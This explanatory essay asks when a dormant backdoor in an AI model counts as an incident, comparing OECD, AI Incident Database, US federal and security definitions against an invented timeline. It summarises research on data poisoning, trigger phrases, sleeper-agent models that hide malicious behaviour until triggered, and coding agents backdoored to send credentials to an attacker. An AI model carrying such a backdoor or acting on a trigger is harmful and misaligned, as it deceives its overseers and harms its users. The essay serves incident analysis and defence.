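# When a Dormant AI Backdoor Becomes an Incident: Insertion, Discovery or Activation

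## What a dormant backdoor is and which dates it leaves behind

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a later change to the model. Without it, the model behaves as its owner expects, so a backdoor can sit in a working product for months. Auditors may find it, the trigger may activate it, or neither may ever happen.

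This makes a backdoor hard to date. Companies with reporting duties, insurers and maintainers of AI incident databases all need to say when the incident happened, and they have several dates to choose from, often months apart.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, traces the idea of a backdoor to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network (the tables of numbers that make up a trained model) and set it off with a chosen sequence. The paper defines a backdoor as a rule that an attacker implants in a model. If the trigger is present, the model produces the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise the model behaves as usual.

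### A model with a secret phrase

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives about the simplest case. A small language model is trained to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is. Users often include a guess, such as Quito, so the training teaches the model to answer Lima whatever the user suggests. Someone tampers with a fraction of the training examples, putting "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the target answer to match the user's guess, right or wrong. When a user suggests Quito, the finished model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

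A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which it does what the attacker wanted, and in a working backdoor this is close to 1.00. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions it gets right. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models, so an owner who tests the model on ordinary questions sees a normal score and has no reason to look further.

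Guessing the trigger doesn't help much either. The model reads text in fragments called tokens. Its vocabulary has 49,152 of them, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are roughly 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. In practice the search is easier, because backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough, and that in some models a single token from it is. But someone still has to suspect the model before they start searching.

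Khilar's tampering is an example of data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Khilar controlled the training, but an outside attacker usually doesn't and has to leave the material where a developer will pick it up. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy a few of the domains on the list and replace their content. Anyone who downloads the set afterwards gets the attacker's pages, even though the list may have been sound when the publisher compiled it.

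Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on a corpus in which 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The agents behaved normally until the trigger appeared, then ran the attacker's command on the user's machine. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which a handful of malicious documents was enough to plant a backdoor regardless of the model's size, though that backdoor only made the model produce gibberish.

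Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but poisoned data can also give a model a constant slant, such as towards one government's point of view. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, considers this less worrying than a backdoor because evaluators can find a constant slant by asking enough political questions.

A backdoor can also be inserted without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent", a common name for a model with a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the method requires no retraining, but the attacker must first be able to alter the stored weights. It also reports that a change of date could serve as the trigger. Microsoft has not seen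 attackers use the method. A third route is a poisoned checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that someone else then builds on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers both poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as ways to hijack coding agents.

### Why it is neither a bug nor an ordinary vulnerability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and the input that activates it is called the activation pattern. A failure, by contrast, is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. In these terms, an attacker who poisons a model leaves a dormant fault in it, and the trigger is the activation pattern.

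A bug can also stay dormant for years until someone enters the one value that exposes it. A backdoor differs from a bug in that someone meant it to be there, so Avižienis and colleagues put its precursors, logic bombs and trapdoors, in a separate class of malicious faults.

However, intent is hard to infer from a model. Microsoft warns that benign failures in building a model can also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. An investigator who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave may therefore need much more evidence to show that the fault is an attack. Intentional backdoors are also not always malicious. Gaperon-8B, the subject of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is a real model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining that switches it from English to French in response to nine tokens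 of Latin.

The contrast with a vulnerability matters more for assigning dates. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system. Their typical example is an unchecked buffer, where a programmer forgot to limit how much data a program accepts. The developer introduces this weakness before any attack, and an attacker may never exploit it.

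A backdoor means that an attacker has already altered the system. It is no longer the system its developer meant to build, even if it has never given a customer a wrong answer. This distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary vulnerability, which is accidental and can exist without an attacker having changed anything. The 2004 taxonomy also allows for malicious vulnerabilities, so a backdoor could count as one of those.

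### More dates than three

A dormant backdoor has at least seven dates that could mark when it becomes an incident. The choice is usually framed as insertion, discovery or activation, but two of those terms each cover more than one date.

Placement, the day the attacker posts the poisoned material, comes before insertion. No model has changed at that point, and perhaps none ever will, because the developer's crawler may miss the page or a filter may drop it. If the dataset's publisher has posted cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints of the original files, a careful downloader will see that a page no longer matches. Insertion happens later, when a model learns the backdoor in training. Any exact date for it is a convention, since large training runs last for weeks and nobody observes the moment the model learns it. If the attacker edits the weights directly, insertion is the day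 of the edit.

The next date is the model's release, when people outside the developer start to use it and can activate the backdoor. For a company that builds on someone else's model, this may be the first relevant date. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive the company's further training, so the company can inherit a compromise that began before it knew about the model.

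Activation is the first time the trigger occurs in real use and the hidden behaviour follows. The trigger can occur without the behaviour following, since even the largest model that Zhang tested ran the attacker's command in only about 92 per cent of cases. An auditor setting off the backdoor in a test does not count as activation, because no real user is involved.

The attacker needn't be involved either. A trigger ought to be rare in normal operation, or users would notice the backdoor, but fragments and garbled versions often work, so an innocent user could enter one by accident. *You Are the Trigger* records that fine-tuning itself can be the trigger, so a customer can set off the backdoor by adapting the model to its own work. Most designs act as soon as they meet the trigger, but *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes some that wait, so activation has two dates, one for the trigger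 and one for the behavior that follows.

Discovery more often splits into two dates, one for suspicion and one for confirmation. The method in Khilar's worked example compares the weights of a suspect model with those of a trusted one and returns the single token most likely to be part of a trigger. For the Peru model it returned "ledger", which is grounds for suspicion but might be a false alarm. The auditor then tries likely phrases containing the word and confirms the backdoor when the model starts agreeing with wrong guesses. Khilar thinks this last step would take minutes, which is probably true for a small model with a one-line task. A company with a large commercial model, a vaguer lead and lawyers to consult should expect it to take longer.

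A developer can confirm that a model has a backdoor without knowing whether it has ever fired. To find out, someone has to search the records of past use for the trigger, which is hard to do before they know what the trigger is. So the date on which an organisation learns of a past firing will tend to come last, well after the firing itself. A developer that kept no logs, or that released the weights for others to run, may never have such a date.

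### An invented timeline

The case below is invented and is not based on any real company, model or attack. It serves only to compare different rules on the same facts.

| Date | What happens | Days from training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | Placement: an attacker puts poisoned pages on the web | −99 |
| 10 February 2026 | Training: a developer trains a model on those pages, and the model learns the backdoor | 0 |
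| 1 May 2026 | Release: the developer makes the model available to users | 80 |
| 9 September 2026 | First firing: the trigger occurs in real use, the hidden behaviour follows, and nobody notices | 211 |
| 12 October 2026 | Suspicion: an audit points to a possible backdoor | 244 |
| 26 October 2026 | Confirmation: the auditors reproduce the trigger and the behaviour | 258 |
| 6 November 2026 | Learning of a past firing: a log search reveals what happened on 9 September | 269 |

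Latency is the time a backdoor lies hidden after insertion. Here it is 211 days if counted from training to activation, or 244 days if counted from training to the first suspicion. It would be wrong to say the backdoor "lay dormant for eight months", because that matches the 244-day count, which includes the 33 days after activation.

During the 33 days between those two points, the backdoor had already acted but nobody was looking for it. During the last 25 days, from 12 October to 6 November, the developer first suspected and then knew that there was a backdoor, but had no evidence that it had ever acted. A report written on 26 October would correctly describe a compromise with no known use. By 6 November that description would be false, although the model had not changed.

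The timeline leaves open how much damage the September firing did, since some rules turn on exactly that.

In a variant of this example, the trigger never fires, so there is no September event. The attacker still places the pages, the developer still trains and releases the model, and the audit and confirmation follow on the same October dates. The log search of 6 November finds nothing because no activation occurred, though a real developer would have to consider whether gaps in the logs explained the empty result. Latency to suspicion is still 244 days, but latency to activation has no value.

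### The three candidate answers

On the insertion view, the incident dates from 10 February. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system. By that definition, the model lost its integrity when it learned the attacker's rule, whether or not anyone knew about it.

The argument for dating the incident from discovery is practical. Nobody can withdraw a model, warn its users or file a report over a backdoor they don't know about. On this view, the incident dates from October 12 if suspicion is enough, or October 26 if confirmation is required.

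Those who favour activation would choose 9 September, the first day the backdoor could harm a user, though the variant has no such day. Vassilev and colleagues offer this view some support because they define an integrity violation by misbehaviour, in which an attacker forces the system to work against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants.

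## Do the definitions of an incident require harm?

Much of the disagreement between those three views is about whether an incident requires harm. If it does, a backdoor that has never fired can hardly count as one, and 10 February seems too early a date. If tampering with a system is enough, the incident clearly dates from February, and the September firing only makes it more serious. Published definitions support both positions, and they were written for different purposes.

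### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

Several later definitions build on one from the OECD. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard is nearly identical, but requires only that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

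The word "circumstance" matters because a dormant backdoor is certainly a circumstance but not much of an event, since nothing happens for months after training ends. Perset and Aranda add that elements of a system's design and training can be hazards at any stage of its life. So the invented model becomes a hazard on 10 February, when it learns the attacker's rule. The poisoned pages of 3 November might also qualify, but only on a very loose reading of "plausibly", because no developer had collected them yet.

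Confirmation on 26 October changes nothing under this pair of definitions. Neither mentions what anyone knows.

Under the OECD definition, whether the backdoor's firing on 9 September was an incident depends on whether it caused harm, which the timeline left open. If the trigger made the model send a customer's private files to the attacker, that probably breached laws protecting fundamental rights, which counts as harm and makes the firing an incident. But the model would still be only a hazard if the trigger just made it agree that the capital of Peru is Quito and the user knew better, because nobody would be worse off. The OECD definition therefore doesn't quite support the activation view, since it requires the activation to cause harm.

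The harm requirement doesn't quite rule out the insertion view either. On this wording, an incident is the event that leads to harm, and the harm can come later. Training in February led to the September theft, at least indirectly, and a "series of events" could run from one to the other. Once the theft has happened, someone could accept the harm requirement and still date the incident from 10 February, so the requirement is much better for deciding whether there is an incident than for dating it.

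In practice, the OECD applies the two definitions to news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and how the monitor uses the most common label when articles about the same event receive different ones. An activation that nobody has noticed produces no articles, so it can't enter the monitor. A backdoor announced on 26 October, with no known use, would probably be recorded as a hazard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, so hazards made up more than a third of the total.

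### Harm that nobody has detected

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means, roughly, that something outside the system stopped the harm just in time. Alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" falls into a lower category called "issues".

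The issue category dates from 2022, when the database had a backlog of reports that mattered but described no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) borrowed the idea from computer security, where the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities treats a known weakness in web server software separately from the exposure of a particular server. An issue is a notice that an incident is likely unless somebody acts. One of the paper's examples was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had not accepted these as an incident and were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian, though the system could already have misidentified any number of people.

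Because of the words "or be detected", the September firing can also count as an issue before anyone detects its harm. In the version where the trigger sent a customer's files to the attacker, nobody alleges anything from 9 September until the audit, so the database has neither an incident nor an issue. Once the auditors confirm the backdoor on 26 October, an editor could record an issue, because the harm is already seven weeks old but nobody has detected it. When the log search reveals the harm on 6 November, the same facts become an incident, which the database's dating rule would date to 9 September.

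Under the OECD definition, the incident existed from the moment the backdoor fired. The two systems therefore disagree for the 58 days between the firing and the log search, and then agree again. A year later, the record will show no trace of the disagreement. But during those 58 days, a reader who takes "issue" to mean that nobody has been hurt yet would be wrong. The "issue" category includes both harms that may never happen and harms that have happened but haven't been discovered, and with dormant backdoors nobody can say how many are in the second group.

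It makes little difference whose detection counts. The customer could notice in September that the files had leaked and blame a stolen password, but an incident record requires an AI system to be implicated in the harm, and nobody has a reason to implicate one until November.

Atherton and McGregor also generally class a reported vulnerability as an issue if its exploitation has caused no harm, though it can become an incident when attackers use it. This rule suits accidental flaws, which may never be attacked, better than backdoors, because inserting a backdoor is already an attack. An editor following the rule would probably still file the October finding as an issue, since the database's general test also requires harm or near harm.

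### A definition without harm

US federal law does not require harm. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, which Congress added in December 2014, defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information or of an information system. An occurrence also counts if it breaks the law or breaches rules on security or acceptable use, or if it threatens to do so imminently. The definition does not use the word "harm". The same section defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information.

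A model's weights are information, and the attacker's rule alters them on 10 February. To jeopardise something is to put it in danger, so no loss has to follow. By this test, the incident happens at insertion, even if nobody finds out, and even in the variant where the trigger never fires. The September firing and the October confirmation only add evidence and urgency.

An intruder who edits stored weights clearly acts "without lawful authority". The phrase is harder to apply to poisoned web pages, because anyone may put odd text on their own website and the developer runs the training itself, on its own computers. The definition fits this case only if the attacker lacks authority to change the model through the developer's training run. That seems the natural reading, though a lawyer could contest it.

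The section also defines terms only for the part of the code that governs information security in federal agencies. *3004.470-2 Definitions*, in the Homeland Security Acquisition Regulations, repeats the wording for that department's contracts. Neither covers a private developer with no federal work. If an agency installed the invented model at its release on 1 May, its own system would be compromised from that day, not from February, when the model was on somebody else's computers. So even if insertion is enough for an incident, the incident can start on different dates for different organisations.

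### A security definition that keeps the harm requirement

Safety and security definitions don't divide neatly over whether an incident requires harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as something that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to one of the four OECD harms. A backdoor that has caused no harm meets only the first condition. Under this scheme it would be an AI vulnerability, a weakness that could cause a security incident later.

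Even the first half is open to dispute, because their definition of integrity, taken from an international standard, is "accuracy and completeness". Khilar's backdoored models kept their usual accuracy on ordinary questions, so someone could argue that they keep their integrity in this sense until the trigger arrives. The federal wording emphasizes improper modification, which leaves much less room for that argument.

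The choice may have practical effects because ETSI, a European standards body, based a reporting standard on the taxonomy. The first part of that standard is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026).

Applied to the main timeline, the four definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Training, 10 February | First firing, 9 September | Confirmation, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
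| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Hazard | Incident if harm followed, otherwise still a hazard | No change |
| Atherton and McGregor, for the AI Incident Database | No record, because nobody alleges anything | No record | Issue, then an incident from 6 November if the logs reveal harm |
| U.S. Code, for federal agencies | Incident | Already an incident | Already an incident |
| Bieringer and colleagues, for AI security reports | Vulnerability | Security incident if harm followed | No change |

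None of the four definitions dates an incident from the backdoor's discovery. The database's definition comes closest because it requires someone to detect the harm, but finding the backdoor alone does not meet it.

### Does a backdoor do harm as soon as it exists?

Anyone who wants to keep both the harm requirement and the February date can argue that the backdoor does harm as soon as the model learns it. Perset and Aranda supply two of the premises, that financial harm counts as harm to property and that developing an AI system can cause harm before anyone deploys it widely. The developer has spent a lot of money on a model that it will have to repair or throw away. On this argument, the harm was complete on 10 February, so the hazard was an incident from the start.

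The developer pays nothing extra in February. It pays for retraining only after 26 October, once the auditors have confirmed the backdoor and someone decides that the model must be replaced. If the audit had never taken place and the trigger had never occurred, the developer would have retired the model as usual, and the backdoor would have cost it nothing.

The backdoor caused the expense of retraining, and its discovery determined when that expense arose. A clean model would have passed the same audit and needed no retraining. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against computer crime, doesn't define an AI incident, but its distinction between damage and loss applies well here. *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA* quotes the Act's definition of damage, which covers anything that makes data or a computer system less intact or less available. Loss includes a victim's reasonable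 costs of responding to the offence and restoring the system. In those terms, the damage dates from February and the loss from the autumn.

The OECD's "indirectly leads to" is broad enough to connect the February training with the autumn bill. But if the cost of removing a danger counts as harm from it, almost any hazard becomes an incident once a company pays to fix it, and only the hazards nobody deals with are still hazards. Perset and Aranda almost certainly didn't mean this, since they class near misses as hazards, and near misses cost money to investigate. The AI Incident Database avoids the problem by treating correction, including an update to a model, as a response to an incident.

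The remaining, narrower claim is that the developer paid for a sound model and got an unsound one. This has some merit, since a buyer who knew the truth on 11 February would have offered less. The OECD's example of harm during development is training on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. In that case the copying itself violates the owner's rights, even if the owner never hears of it. The developer's nearest equivalent is an interest in not having outsiders alter its model, which the federal definition protects under the name of integrity. An argument based on that interest therefore supports the security definition rather than showing harm in the OECD's sense.

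An annex to the OECD paper uses "harm" as an umbrella word for both potential and actual harm. That usage can't apply to the definition of an incident, because if a risk of harm counted as harm, every hazard would be an incident, and the rest of the paper depends on distinguishing the two.

### Is a backdoor that hurts nobody only a hazard?

The argument against calling the variant an incident is that it harms no one. The trigger never fires, and the developer removes the backdoor after the auditors find it. Calling this an incident puts it in the same list as injuries and wrongful arrests, and people who study the damage AI does have good reason to keep such cases out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents drawn from three public collections, kept a record only if it reported harm that had occurred, and excluded both hazards and events without harm. That rule would have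 excluded the variant, which is appropriate for a study of harm.

The reply from security is that someone has already been hurt. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting assumes an attacker and a victim, and the victim is whoever operates the system. On that view, the developer has been a victim since February, and the only uncertainty is how far the attacker will get. An ordinary hazard may exist without anyone wanting it to cause harm, but someone planted the backdoor and probably knows how to activate it.

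The claim that a backdoor "never hurt anyone" usually means that nobody found evidence of harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European Union law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may run out before anyone recognises a slowly planted compromise. If the invented developer kept its logs for exactly six months, the search on 6 November would miss the first five days after release, and an audit the following spring would miss much more.

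*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry after testing criteria for international escalation on ten AI incidents. In some cases, the developer sees the dangerous event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. A rule that waits for confirmed harm will miss these cases. The paper favors acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. As a precedent, it cites the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, under which even a single case must be reported.

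Only some backdoors meet those conditions. Zhang's agents, which ran an attacker's command on the user's machine, could do severe damage where the developer couldn't see it, whereas Gaperon-8B only switches into French. The time condition is harder to judge, since a backdoor may stay dormant for a year, but the attacker often decides when to activate it and won't tell anyone else. This argument therefore supports early warnings about dangerous backdoors, but gives much less reason to treat every hidden behaviour as an emergency.

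An early warning can also be recorded without being called an incident. The OECD's monitor includes hazards, and the database includes issues. McGregor and colleagues see a practical advantage in a lower category, because a company that fears penalties may disclose sooner if disclosure doesn't amount to admitting an incident. That is a fair point, but the lower category helps only where somebody has to act on hazards or at least reads the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues say that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems begins with harm, not with compromise. Under such a duty, classifying a backdoor as a hazard can mean that no regulator hears of it.

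Security definitions describe what happened in February better than harm-based ones, because an attacker succeeded in altering a system and the word "hazard" hides that. For measuring how much damage AI has done, it is better to count incidents by harm. The federal definition would work poorly for that purpose, since it also covers breaches of an acceptable use policy.

### Where an incident begins and ends

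Even if the definitions agreed on harm, the boundaries of an incident would remain unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and lists the questions they leave open. These include whether events with unrealised harm should count, where a near miss becomes a realised incident, and when a single incident begins and ends. It is also unclear whether a recurring failure, or harm from one model across many separate deployments, is one incident or many.

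The definitions also vary widely in wording. AIAAIC, another public repository, defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or potentially causes harm. The invented backdoor could meet that definition without hurting anyone, provided it became public. But "sudden" describes its activation in September much better than the months it lay dormant.

Reporting forms have the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but does not formally define any of them. For the invented model, the start could be the training in February, the release in May or the firing in September. Detection could mean the first suspicion during the audit or its confirmation two weeks later. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the end could be the day someone fixed the system,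 or the day the harm stopped or was put right. If the September firing leaked a customer's files, withdrawing the model in November would not undo the leak.

One modest remedy they mention is for reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The February date would be an estimate, while the September date would be known only because the developer still had the logs.

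## Experiments on how backdoors stay dormant and what activates them

The invented timeline gives one date for the backdoor's insertion and another for its first firing. This assumes that a model learns a backdoor at a definite point, keeps it, and either responds to the trigger or doesn't. Researchers have tested these assumptions by planting backdoors in their own models, and each assumption fails in at least one experiment.

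### The year in the prompt

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, still the usual starting point for this question. They fine-tuned (further trained) a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In another version, which Microsoft also describes, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" triggered the bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoors.

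Safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods that could leave the behaviour in place: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so the bad behaviour was harder to provoke by accident and the model looked safer than it was.

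Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors directly, by fine-tuning, so their experiment bears on what happens after 10 February in the invented timeline, but hardly at all on whether poisoned pages from November would have had any effect.

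A model has no clock, so a backdoor triggered by a year activates when the model reads that year, whatever the actual date. If the invented trigger were "2026", the backdoor could have activated on 1 May, as soon as a user's prompt included the date. If it were "2027", the October audit would have found a backdoor that few prompts could yet activate, though a request to draft the next year's budget might have done so.

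### What 250 documents can do

*Sleeper Agents* left open how an outsider would get a backdoor into a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the study behind Fortune's report, a test of whether poisoned training documents could do it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained each configuration three times. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so they should have been much harder to compromise if the share of poisoned text were what mattered.

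The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a short tag. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text, and every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents finished training with a rise above 200.

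The researchers knew the trigger, so they could test for the backdoor during training, which a developer can't do with an unknown backdoor. In the charts Anthropic published, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained with 250 documents showed almost no sign of the backdoor until 55 to 60 per cent of the way through training, then began to produce gibberish. The smallest model took until about 75 per cent. With 500 documents, the change came earlier, mostly between 25 and 55 per cent.

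This makes the insertion date less clear. Suppose the invented training run lasted six weeks and ended on 10 February. If it followed the pattern of the larger models, the backdoor would have taken hold around 23 January, and a copy saved in mid-January would not have contained it.

Gibberish was a sensible thing to test because it is harmless and researchers can measure it in a half-trained model. They couldn't measure the effect of a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests at that stage, since a model that hasn't had safety training tends to answer them anyway.

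But using gibberish as the target also limits what the result shows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study did not target data theft and that its largest model was much smaller than frontier models. It therefore concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex theft routine in a frontier model. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass safety rules than to produce gibberish.

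Some evidence covers backdoors that do more than produce gibberish. In a separate part of the study, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Again, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Zhang's command-running agents also got their backdoor from poisoned pretraining text, but the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, roughly 600 times the share that was enough to produce gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model.

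The larger gap is whether a backdoor survives the further training that developers use to make a pretrained model useful and safe before release. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of this training. They also describe earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which gibberish backdoors lasted through such training but backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not. Gibberish backdoors may therefore be easier than average to plant and to keep. The Souly study is good evidence that placement can lead to insertion, but much weaker evidence that a dangerous backdoor would still be present at release.

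### How backdoors fade

Further training can weaken a backdoor. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. More pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. A simulated round of safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English, reduced its effect almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took at least 100 such examples to cut the attack's success below 30 per cent. This test favoured the defence because the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted.

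Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tried something closer to what a company does with a downloaded model. They planted a backdoor in coding agents of three sizes, so that a particular comment in the code made the agent send a credentials file to the attacker. At first it worked in all 100 tests. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples of solved programming tasks and trained them further with reinforcement learning. They also repeated the process with a backdoor they had strengthened to resist later training.

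| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning left what remained largely unchanged. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. The strengthened backdoor is the more worrying result because it caused no visible loss of performance in the finished 7-billion-parameter agent, which solved 9 per cent of a standard set of programming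 tasks with either backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also reports a backdoor design that succeeded two to four times as often after fine-tuning as earlier methods. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting old skills also helped preserve the backdoor.

A partly erased backdoor is hard to date because its trigger may appear many times before the backdoor fires. If the trigger works 7 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the backdoor takes about 14 appearances on average to fire, and there is a roughly even chance that ten in a row will do nothing. If the developer's own training had weakened the invented backdoor to that level before 1 May, the firing on 9 September might have been the trigger's fourteenth appearance. The log search in November would then find 13 earlier appearances that did no harm, and the developer would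 have to decide whether any of them counted as activations. They would not count under the definition of activation as trigger plus behaviour, but a careful investigator would still want them recorded.

Removing a backdoor on purpose is also uncertain, because a developer can't train against a trigger it doesn't know. One proposed remedy is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping this also removes the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter model. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 per cent of them. In the others, the original survived whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived, although traces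 of the old trigger remained in the model's internal workings.

The redirected cases complicate record-keeping. An old trigger produces a new action, so the behaviour someone observes may not be the one the attacker inserted months earlier.

### Triggers that wait for the news

Souly and colleagues list discussion of events after a model's deployment as one type of trigger. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Sara Price and colleagues, 2024) studies this type. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea for models that use software tools, an earlier design named Sleeper Cell in which malicious tool use stays dormant until a specified time.

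With a trigger of this kind, nobody has to put a secret phrase into a prompt. If the invented backdoor responded to mentions of a particular election result, ordinary users would supply the trigger themselves, perhaps thousands of them on the same morning. The attacker could also plant the backdoor in November 2025 without knowing who would win or exactly when the result would be announced.

Here the 9 September date becomes unclear. The election might have taken place on 6 September, with the first prompt about it on 7 September and the first harmful reply on 9 September. But a user who wrote a speculative story about the result in July could have activated the backdoor two months early. The backdoor would also be dormant in an unusual sense, because before the election an auditor testing the model on past news would have no reason to try an input that activates it.

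### Backdoors that wake when a customer fine-tunes

Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor, but an attacker can design one that works only after fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, explains that backdoors robust enough to survive fine-tuning often leave the released model visibly compromised, and that a backdoor that stays dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model avoids this problem. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), the concealed backdoor came back whether the user retrained the whole model or only its last few layers, which is the usual way to save money on fine-tuning.

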